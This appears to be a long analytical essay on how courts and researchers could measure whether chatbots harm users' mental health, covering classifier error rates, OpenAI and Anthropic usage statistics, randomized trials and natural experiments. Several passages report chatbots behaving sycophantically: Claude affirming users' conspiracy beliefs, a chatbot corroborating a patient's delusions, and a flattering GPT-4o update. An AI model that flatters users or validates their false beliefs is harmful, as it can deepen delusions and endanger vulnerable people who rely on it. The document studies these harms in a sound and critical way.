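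### When the classifier is wrong

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it leaves unflagged. Suppose 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, truly show a sign of suicidal intent. A classifier with 90% sensitivity would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. If its specificity is 99.9%, it would also wrongly flag about 1,000 of the other 998,500 users.

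| Specificity | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99% | 1,350 | about 10,000 | 12% |

At 99% specificity, a company that simply counted flags would report more than 11,000 users in danger instead of 1,500. The general relationship, where p is the true share of users who show the sign, is:

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

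A company that knows its error rates can work backwards:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI's 0.15% could be too high if it counts every user a classifier flagged, without correcting for errors. A classifier that caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users would flag 0.15% of users when the true share was about 0.056%, or roughly 445,000 people a week instead of 1.2 million. If it wrongly flagged 0.15% of other users, every flag could be wrong. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it does not give its error rates or say whether it corrected the estimates for them.

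Reviewers can check the flags fairly easily. If they read 400 flagged conversations chosen at random, they can estimate the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points. Missed cases are much harder to find, because in the example only about one unflagged user in 6,650 is a real case. A company may therefore have a good estimate of how many of its flags are wrong but know very little about how many people it has missed.

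Clinicians can also disagree. OpenAI reports that experts who rated the quality of ChatGPT's replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were bad and two experts guessed at random, they would agree half the time, so 75% agreement is midway between guessing and perfect agreement. OpenAI gives no equivalent figure for its detection of users in danger, which the headline estimates depend on.

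Classifiers built for other purposes can overcount people at risk. Anthropic uses a classifier to decide when to show Claude's users a crisis helpline, and it flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as real ones. Showing the helpline to someone writing a novel does little harm, but a count of people at risk should exclude them. Classifiers can also miss real danger. OpenAI has said that when ChatGPT failed to block dangerous content, it was usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was.

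The wording of the classifier's instructions also affects the counts. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude answer outside researchers' questions about samples of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. If a plaintiff's expert classified logs this way, the defence could easily challenge the count.

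Classifier errors can make a real difference between two chatbots look smaller. Suppose 0.3% of one model's users show suicidal intent, against 0.15% of another's. At 99.9% specificity, the classifier flags about 0.37% and 0.23% of users, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.6. At 99% specificity, it falls to about 1.1. A plaintiff who must show a relative risk above 2 could therefore lose because of these errors, even if the true ratio is above 2.

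False positives can also make heavy users seem to be at greater risk when they are not. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, each week it will flag about 0.1% of people who send 100 messages and 1% of people who send 1,000. Risk would seem to rise with use even if every user were well, and this could be mistaken for the gradient that Hill counted as evidence of a cause.

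### Has ChatGPT become safer?

OpenAI published its estimates when it announced an update to ChatGPT, released on 3 October 2025. It said the update had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% both in conversations about psychosis and mania and in those about suicide, and by 80% in those about emotional reliance. The reported improvement could help plaintiffs more than the headcounts do, because plaintiffs who allege a defective design need a safer version for comparison, and OpenAI has described one that it was able to release within two months.

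The comparison is with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, but the first eight coordinated suits blame GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, OpenAI relies on clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer bad ones from the new model. OpenAI also does not say how common bad replies were in ordinary use. If bad replies had reached a tenth of the 1.2 million users who show suicidal intent, a 65% cut would spare 78,000 people a week from receiving them, but only 7,800 if they had reached one in a hundred. Nobody knows how many of those replies would have led to an injury.

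OpenAI's test scores are less reliable than they look. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, gives the August version 27% on mental health and the October version 93%. Language models did the grading, and OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly. A model will do poorly on cases chosen because it failed them, so some of the rise probably comes from the choice of questions.

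Another test covers users who express an intention to harm themselves. In the October report, the August version of the model scored 87% and the October version scored 93%. When OpenAI ran a new set of questions in November, both versions scored 89%. The models were the same, so the improvement on this test depended on which questions were used.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which contains the November scores, also includes results from A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions to different users and compares what happens. These results sometimes contradicted the scores on the prepared questions. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance questions, at 79% against 81%, but it gave fewer bad replies in live use, and OpenAI was confident of that difference. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on the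 mental health questions but perhaps slightly better in live use.

If the company assigns the versions at random, an A/B test removes the problem that different people choose different models. But bad replies may be too rare for the test to compare the versions reliably. If they occur in one conversation in 100,000, a test with a million conversations per version would find about ten for each, and chance alone could easily change that to five or 15. OpenAI accordingly describes most of its early results as having low statistical confidence. The tests also measure only replies, so even a precise result would not show what happened to the users.

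In August 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's score on its standard self-harm questions had risen from 84% to 94% after updates in May and June, but warned against comparing such scores with those in earlier reports. *Moral hazard*, an opinion piece in DT Next, rightly complained that OpenAI had published its October 2025 estimates without earlier figures that would show whether things were getting better. Monthly rates from the same classifier would be more useful than any of these scores.

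### Anthropic's study of Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, described more of their method than OpenAI did. The team, mainly at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads someone to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that is not really their own, or act against their own values.

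A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on each measure as none, mild, moderate or severe. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the severe rates as fractions.

| What the conversation might do | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Distort the user's beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
| Replace the user's moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
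| Replace the user's own decisions | 1 in 6,000 |

About one conversation in 300 also showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. These are shares of conversations, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's shares of weekly users.

When the researchers checked the larger model against human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human one. This is a loose test for rare, serious cases, because a model that rated every moderate case as severe would pass it but could greatly overstate the rate of severe cases. The first step also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are not precise.

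Their main caveat is that the table counts conversations with the potential to mislead someone, because it is rarely possible to tell from a transcript whether they did. They separately looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). They think the true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret something do not go back and tell the chatbot. However, conversations flagged by mistake would make the estimates too high.

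In some of the worst conversations, Claude told users that they were right about a conspiracy against them and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The researchers found that Claude more often endorsed what users already believed than invented falsehoods. This supports the allegation that sycophancy can feed a delusion, but it also means that many users held the belief before they talked to Claude. A plaintiff would still have to show that the belief would have faded, or done less damage, if the chatbot had disagreed.

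The rate varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. If Anthropic gained many more users who were programmers, its overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships were just as risky as before.

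Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Troubling conversations became more common, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the increase to any model version, as a plaintiff might want to, because it was gradual and the mix of users who left ratings may have changed.

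Users rated the troubling conversations more favourably than average, so user satisfaction is a poor defence against claims of harm. The ratings also weaken another Anthropic finding, reported in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), that people who discuss emotional problems with Claude tend to sound more positive as the conversation goes on. Some of them may have felt better, but a person may also sound happier after a chatbot confirms his false belief that others are conspiring against him.

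### Suicidal thoughts without chatbots

Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. If each of them had such thoughts in only one week of the year, about 0.24% of that age group would have them in an average week. If the thoughts lasted four weeks, the share would be about 1%. Both are higher than OpenAI's 0.15%.

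The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that ChatGPT's users are safer than other people. OpenAI counts signs of planning or intent, which are rarer than thoughts. Its users include older people and people in many other countries. Most importantly, it can count only people who tell ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts or plans. In the following invented example, 1% of users would have suicidal thoughts in a given week if they did not use ChatGPT.

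| ChatGPT's effect | Users with suicidal thoughts | Share of them who tell ChatGPT | Share of users counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the risk by a fifth | 0.8% | 18.75% | 0.15% |
| None | 1% | 15% | 0.15% |
| Raises the risk by a fifth | 1.2% | 12.5% | 0.15% |

The count is the same whether the relative risk is 0.8, 1 or 1.2. To tell which row is correct, researchers would need to know how many users had suicidal thoughts but didn't mention them, which they can't learn from the logs.

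A count well above the population rate would not prove harm either, because distressed people turn to chatbots for help. They may also be more candid with a chatbot than with an interviewer. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A survey could easily have missed her. If many people are like her, a chatbot's logs could contain more suicidal users than a survey would predict, even if the chatbot had not made anyone worse.

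A careful comparison would at least match users with people of the same age, sex and country, but OpenAI often has to guess these. Its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) relies on inferred age and location, and on whether users have typically feminine names. Suicidal thoughts vary so much with age that a modest error in guessing ages could create a false excess of a fifth among users or hide a real one.

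### What else is in the logs

Logs are much better evidence of what a chatbot did than of how many people it harmed.

| Question | What a log can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Which accounts used the chatbot | Who was typing, if people shared an account |
| Dose | Messages, hours and length of sessions | Which part of the use mattered |
| Timing | When a danger sign first appeared in a conversation | Whether the illness had begun earlier |
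| Model version | Which model wrote each reply | Why the user was on that model |
| Content | What the chatbot wrote | What effect the words had |
| Safeguards | Whether the chatbot refused, suggested a helpline or sent an alert | Whether anyone acted on it |
| The company's knowledge | What its systems flagged and what staff reviewed | Whether an unread flag counts as knowledge |

Most published figures on dose are averages. OpenAI says teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026)). The average is reassuring about teenagers in general, but up to 20,000 in every million could still be having sessions that long. If any group has a relative risk above 2, it is probably these heavy users. Researchers could use the logs to study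 them separately.

OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to a Chinese news site's account of the same report (凤凰网, *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). Some would have stopped anyway. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random group of teenagers and comparing them with those who saw it.

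OpenAI's logs could settle a dispute over ChatGPT's alerts to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media in October 2026, describes tests in which adults posing as teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that a link can take hours to become active, so most of the tests had probably finished too early. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The testers could see only whether an alert email arrived, but OpenAI's records should show when each link became active, when a classifier flagged the conversation and when an alert went out.

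Logs and related records can also show what a company knew, which matters for negligence and punitive damages. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Not having searched is a weak excuse for not knowing, because the company had the conversations and was already scanning them for other things. Since October 2025, OpenAI has not been able to claim that it was unaware of users in distress.

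OpenAI may also now know more about individual users. In May 2026 it introduced safety summaries, short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs so that ChatGPT can consider them in later conversations. If a user died after ChatGPT had stored such a note, the family could argue that OpenAI had recognised the danger. OpenAI keeps these notes only for a limited time, so the family might have to act quickly.

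### What the logs leave out

Deaths are hard to detect in logs because people stop using a chatbot for many reasons. Suppose 1,500 of a million users express suicidal intent in a month, and 5% of all users leave each month for ordinary reasons. About 75 of the 1,500 would stop using the chatbot even if none of them came to harm. Without death certificates or hospital records, researchers could not distinguish a few deaths from these ordinary departures.

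Conversation logs also don't record the rest of a user's life. A user may mention a divorce but not a new prescription, or complain of loneliness without saying that it began years earlier. A court would want to examine these confounders, and a company that adjusts only for what users typed will miss many of them. The problem is worse when researchers cannot link a user's conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they could not tell whether a user got better or worse over the following month.

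People also use more than one chatbot. Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots* reports a Pew survey in which 59% of American teenagers said they used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini and 20% Meta AI. Those shares add up to 102%, but only 64% use any chatbot, so teenage users average at least 1.6 chatbots each. A girl who spends ten minutes a day on ChatGPT could be spending three hours on another company's app. A study based only on OpenAI's logs would count her as a light user, and any harm from the other app would make light use of ChatGPT look more dangerous than it is.

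OpenAI's rates cover only people active in a given week, so they leave out anyone who has stopped using the chatbot. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are in danger one month, and by the next month 500 of them have died, gone into hospital or given up the chatbot because it made them worse. If nobody else changes, 1,000 users in danger remain, and the company's rate falls by about a third.

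## Trials, model changes and health records

Randomized trials can show how a chatbot's users would have fared without it, which logs cannot. Because people are assigned at random, distressed people are about as likely to end up in one group as in another. Several trials have tested chatbots this way on hundreds or thousands of people for a few weeks. They found small effects, some harmful and some helpful, mostly on loneliness and attachment, but all were far too small to study suicide.

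### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed the 981 who finished. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the model blamed in the first eight coordinated suits. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly gave each person a text version, a formal voice or an expressive voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss a set personal topic each day, a set impersonal topic or anything they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

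Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence (needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life). The table gives differences in points on each scale, adjusted for people's earlier scores and the time they spent with the chatbot.

| Outcome | Neutral voice rather than text | Engaging voice rather than text | Personal topics rather than free choice | Heavier use (one standard deviation) |
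|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The last column attracted the most attention, but it shows only a correlation. The study did not assign how long people used the chatbot, so lonely people may have chosen to use it for longer. The correlation is also weak, since the difference of 0.03 is about a twenty-fifth of the standard deviation in loneliness scores at the start, which was 0.77.

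The other columns compare randomised groups, but two choices in the analysis weaken those comparisons. The first is adjusting for time spent talking, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day for people with the engaging voice and 4.4 for people with text. If a voice does harm by keeping people talking, this adjustment removes that harm from the comparison. The analysis also seems to treat each person's five weekly scores as if they came from five people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Fang and colleagues ran a second analysis that allowed for repeated measurements of the same person, and it found no statistically significant differences between the assigned groups. The link between heavier use and dependence shrank from 0.11 to 0.03 but remained significant.

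Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether people would have been better off without it. By the end of the month, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the season could have caused either change. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, far less than families describe in the lawsuits.

About six in ten people also dropped out of the trial, which recruited 2,539 people according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). If people upset by one version were more likely to leave, that version would look safer than it was.

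The same paper describes a study of ordinary ChatGPT users, in which classifiers searched more than three million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling a user by a pet name. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for up to three months. For most of these users, a given sign appeared in few or none of their conversations, but for some in the top tenth it appeared in more than half. If harm is similarly concentrated, an average over all users would hide a group with a much higher relative risk (RR). Over time, the signs became more common in a few heavy users' conversations but not in most. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those few users' lives caused the increase.

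### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can have existing chatbot users stop for a while, although this does not turn them back into non-users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI assistant web addresses. During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. There was no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing.

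Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than for company. Some said that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. A chatbot could plausibly make people lonelier by replacing these conversations, even if none of its replies were harmful, and a classifier looking for dangerous conversations would miss this.

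Under the same bell-curve assumption used to convert Facebook's small effect into an RR of 1.11, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations would raise the share of people who are severely lonely from 10% to about 11.9%. That is an RR of 1.19, almost the same as in the invented chatbot example. But the trial's margin of error is wide, running from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, which gives an RR between 1.02 and 1.37 on the same assumptions.

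There are other reasons for caution. About 26% of the one-day group had dropped out by the end of the two weeks, compared with 14% of the other group, although reweighting the data to account for this gave similar results. As in Meta's Project Mercury, participants may have felt better because they expected to. They also had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. The benefit of stopping was no greater for people who used AI for more hours a day, though it was greater for those who had held an account longer.

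### Changing one feature

A plaintiff who calls sycophancy a defect needs a comparison with a chatbot that flatters less, and one trial provides it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The three chatbots had the same instructions on tone and style and differed only in how they responded to the user's opinions.

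At the end of the experiment, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They did not spend less time with others. The researchers suggest that people were comparing their friends with a chatbot that made them feel understood without effort. In a separate experiment, 55% of 500 people who tried all three chatbots wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. A company could cite that preference as a benefit of the design, while a plaintiff could cite it as evidence that the company had a motive to keep the design.

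In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied warmth instead. They adjusted an open-weight model's internal calculations to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned these to 2,028 British adults, who talked to them every weekday for four weeks. A warm chatbot made people six points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. Attachment was strongest with moderate warmth and weaker with the warmest version. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the warmth at which attachment peaked.

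They also looked for a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency, in which a person grows sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm chatbot rather than a cold one. The published figures imply rates of roughly 25% with the warm chatbot and 21% with the cold one, an RR of about 1.2. When the warm chatbot also discussed personal and emotional topics and the cold one discussed politics, the difference was one extra case for every 11 people, with an RR of about 1.5. Randomisation makes confounding an unlikely explanation, so this is some of the best available evidence that a design choice can cause something like dependency.

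An RR of 1.5 would still not satisfy the doubling rule, because only a third of the cases among people with the warm chatbot are due to its warmth and topics. The pattern is also very different from the dependency alleged in the lawsuits. About a fifth of people with a deliberately cold chatbot showed it too, and people could show it without any disruption to their lives.

Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth on emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. That result rules out a large average effect over four weeks, but not a small one that would matter across a population. On the same bell-curve assumption, worsening everyone's emotional health by 0.05 standard deviations would raise the share in serious difficulty from 10% to 10.9%, or 9,000 more people per million.

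### Trials that found a benefit or no effect

Chatbots built for therapy have done better. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial in which adults with serious symptoms improved more with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an app with a chatbot that coaches users and encourages them to see other people. Over six weeks, the 486 students from three American colleges became less lonely on average, and those with the app improved slightly more than those on the waiting list. App users also reported more positive feelings, but the app had no significant effect on depression or anxiety.

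People on a waiting list know they are missing something, so these comparisons tend to make whatever the other group gets look better than it is. Two of the researchers who tested the student app work for the company that makes it, and a third owns shares in the company. Neither trial shows that ChatGPT or Character.AI has the same benefits, just as a trial of a supervised exercise class would not show that gym membership makes people fit.

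Two trials gave the control group an activity. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing a one-sentence diary. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved students' mood after a conversation but reduced loneliness no more than the diary did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the other trial, in which 183 people spent 21 days with either a companion chatbot or word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

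A chatbot may therefore relieve loneliness about as well as a diary and less well than a conversation with a stranger. These results would help a company answer the claim that chatbots generally make people lonely. They would be much less useful against a claim about one model's response to a suicidal teenager, because all these trials lasted only weeks, and those whose participants are described recruited adults or college students.

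### Twelve million users in each group

In a trial of 2,000 people lasting four weeks, the expected number of suicides at the American rate of 14 per 100,000 a year is about 0.02. A trial of suicide would have to be enormous. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]/(p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the risk in one group and p₁ the risk in the other. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. If one chatbot raises the suicide rate by 10%, from 14 to 15.4 per 100,000, n is about 11.8 million people in each group. Over a year, we would expect about 1,650 deaths in one group and 1,815 in the other. Chance alone commonly shifts the difference by about 60, so the extra 165 deaths would usually stand out. With a million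 people in each group, the expected difference would be only 14 deaths, and chance would often hide it.

A study needs fewer people when the outcome is more common. The table applies the formula to three outcomes. Its figures are based on an assumption that 0.6% of users attempt suicide in a year and on OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week.

| True increase | Suicide, over a year | Suicide attempt, over a year | Suicidal language, over a week |
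|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8 million per group | 270,000 | 1.1 million |
| 20% | 3.1 million | 71,000 | 290,000 |
| 50% | 560,000 | 13,000 | 52,000 |
| 100% | 170,000 | 3,900 | 16,000 |

Only a few chatbot providers have enough users for the trials in the first column. Two groups of 11.8 million would include about a third of ChatGPT's weekly American users, whom the plaintiffs put at 67.7 million. The company would also have to match accounts with death records. Some people in each group would use other chatbots. If this halved the difference between the groups, from 10% to 5%, the trial would need about 46 million people in each group. The total of 92 million is more than ChatGPT's weekly users in the whole country.

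Suicidal language is much easier to study, since a provider can count it automatically within a week. But, as with OpenAI's weekly counts, a fall might mean only that users had stopped confiding in a less friendly chatbot. Counts of hospital visits don't depend on what users tell the chatbot, but a safer chatbot might persuade more people in danger to go to hospital, so visits could rise while deaths fell. Suicide attempts are probably the best compromise, provided researchers find them in medical records or by asking everyone in both groups, rather than by waiting for users to mention them.

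### Is it right to withhold the safer version?

OpenAI already compares versions of ChatGPT in A/B tests, but the published results cover only the chatbot's replies. Measuring users' health as well would turn such a test into a trial of whether the chatbot causes harm, which would raise some hard ethical problems.

If the older model raises suicides by 10%, a year-long trial would include about 165 deaths that the newer model would have prevented. Researchers normally justify random assignment by saying that they don't know which treatment is better, but a company that has announced a safer model cannot easily claim not to know. Independent monitors could stop the trial once the difference became clear, but because these deaths are so rare, many people might die before then.

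A company could instead release the update in stages and choose at random who gets it first. No company has to update everyone on the same day, and a new version may have faults, so a short delay is easier to defend. If 11.8 million people waited two weeks for a model that removed the 10% increase, about six of them would die because of the delay. Two weeks would be long enough to compare suicidal language and the quality of replies, but far too short to compare deaths.

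Consent is also a problem. Phang and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, wrote that users should know about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and opt in to them. If 5% of ChatGPT's American users agreed, each group would have about 1.7 million people, enough to detect a 27% rise in suicides but not a 10% rise. The people who agreed might be less troubled than those who refused. Random assignment would still make the comparison between groups fair, but the result might not apply to the users most at risk.

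### When a model changes for everyone

Some changes to chatbots have happened without a trial, and researchers can study these as natural experiments. The simplest method compares users' outcomes before and after the change, but anything else that happened at the same time could explain the difference. A difference-in-differences study subtracts the difference in outcomes over the same period in a similar group that the chatbot change did not affect. The study of states' prescription forms and OxyContin used the same approach.

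In November 2025, Character.AI barred people under 18 from having open-ended conversations. Researchers could estimate the effect on self-harm by comparing these users with those aged 18 to 20, whom the restriction did not affect. Suppose, using invented figures, that the monthly rate of hospital visits for self-harm per 100,000 users falls from 50 to 44 in the younger group and from 60 to 58 in the older group. The younger group's rate falls by six and the older group's by two, so the estimated effect is four fewer monthly visits per 100,000 users. This method assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the restriction. Researchers can check whether the rates moved together in earlier months, though school holidays and examinations may affect a 16-year-old differently from a 20-year-old.

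| Event | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a more flattering GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdraws it within days | Users of other chatbots | Very short exposure |
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as ChatGPT's standard model in August 2025 | Light users of GPT-4o | Heavy users may be recovering from a crisis anyway |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 | People who had already switched | Those who stayed had chosen the model |
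| Character.AI restricts minors in November 2025 | Users just over 18 | False ages, and moves to other apps |
| A service fails for some hours | The same hours in other weeks | Too short to affect most illnesses |
| Italy blocks ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 | Neighbouring countries | Few users then, and ways around the block |

The April update looks like the most useful of these to a plaintiff, because it changed the feature that plaintiffs call defective, and users did not choose the change. But it probably did not last long enough to reveal a rise in suicides. If 67.7 million Americans had used the flattering version for four days, about 104 of them would have died by suicide in that time at the national rate. Even if researchers knew exactly which of the dead had used ChatGPT, the update would have had to raise that number by more than a quarter for them to have an 80% chance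 of detecting the increase. National statistics would be even less useful, because more than 500 Americans die by suicide in any four days, and that number ordinarily varies by almost as much as the increase researchers would be looking for. A delusion that began in April also might not lead to a death until June.

The replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 lasted longer and affected many more people, but it left no obvious group of unaffected ChatGPT users for comparison. Comparing heavy users with light ones could mislead, because people may talk to a chatbot most when their lives are going worst, and many would feel better a month later whatever model they were using. Researchers could then mistake that recovery for an effect of the new model. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for paying customers soon afterwards, so those most attached to it could return.

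Retiring a model can itself cause distress. If self-harm rose after the final retirement of GPT-4o, a company might say that the model had been protecting people, while a plaintiff might say that it had made them dependent. Either explanation would fit a rise in the first few weeks. Following people for longer could help distinguish the two, because withdrawal symptoms should pass, whereas the effects of losing real support might not.

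Little of this work seems to have been done yet. In December 2025 Kirk and colleagues could refer only to "circumstantial reports" of distress when companion chatbots failed or changed, and there seems to be no published estimate of how any of these events affected rates of self-harm or hospital treatment. A provider could do much of the analysis with records it already has, starting by comparing the conversations of people who moved to a new model on different days.

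### Surveys and medical records

Observational studies can follow people for longer than any of the trials has done. *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), an article on a wellbeing app's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Greater use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted more use. Repeated surveys let researchers compare people who were equally lonely at the start, so they deal with reverse causation much better than a single survey does. But an event between surveys, such as the end of a marriage, may still lead someone both to turn to a chatbot and to become lonelier.

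*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. The trial by Zhao and colleagues makes this link more persuasive, because people in it saw more of each other when they gave up AI. The findings of Ibrahim and colleagues fit less well, because their participants were less satisfied with their social lives but did not spend less time with others.

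Medical records can reveal illnesses too rare for a trial or survey. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched notes on psychiatric patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for words connected with AI. Two researchers read the notes of patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder to separate harmless use, such as looking for recipes, from use that had made the psychosis worse. They then sorted the harmful cases by the part the chatbot seemed to have played, such as setting off new symptoms in a healthy person or worsening existing ones.

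This distinction matters in court, because a company whose chatbot worsened an illness may owe less than one whose chatbot started it. But the design has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these patients would have become as ill without a chatbot. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year. About 13,500 of ChatGPT's 67.7 million American users would then have one even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would probably have talked to it about their delusions. The number of recorded cases also depends on whether doctors ask about chatbots. They have had more reason to ask since the lawsuits began, so recorded cases could rise even if illness did not.

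Even when a patient's conversations are available, it can be hard to tell whether a chatbot caused harm. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. His doctors attributed the episode to a drug. The chatbot may still have prolonged it or kept him from treatment, but nobody can observe how the episode would have gone without the conversations. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that such case reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

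A better study would link account records to hospital records and check whether each patient admitted with psychosis had used a chatbot more in the week before admission than in an ordinary week several months earlier. Genes, childhood and long-standing illness are the same in both weeks, so they could not explain a difference. Early psychosis could still explain it, because people who are becoming ill often stop sleeping and may spend the night talking to a chatbot. To tell whether the chatbot contributed to the illness or the illness led to more chatbot use, researchers would need to know which model each person was using. They would then need to compare patients whom the company happened to move to a safer model shortly before they became ill with patients who were still waiting for that model.

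## Getting the records, and who loses when they are missing

A study linking chatbot use to hospital treatment would need conversations from the chatbot provider and diagnoses from hospitals, and a researcher usually has no right to either. A plaintiff can ask a court to order disclosure, but by then some of the conversations may no longer exist.

### What disappears first

Under the policy OpenAI described in 2025, ChatGPT keeps a conversation until the user deletes it. OpenAI then erases its copy within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. It also erases temporary chats, which never appear in a user's history, within 30 days. A family may not know what to ask for until much later. The Habibs waited three months for news from investigators, long enough for OpenAI to erase anything their son had deleted.

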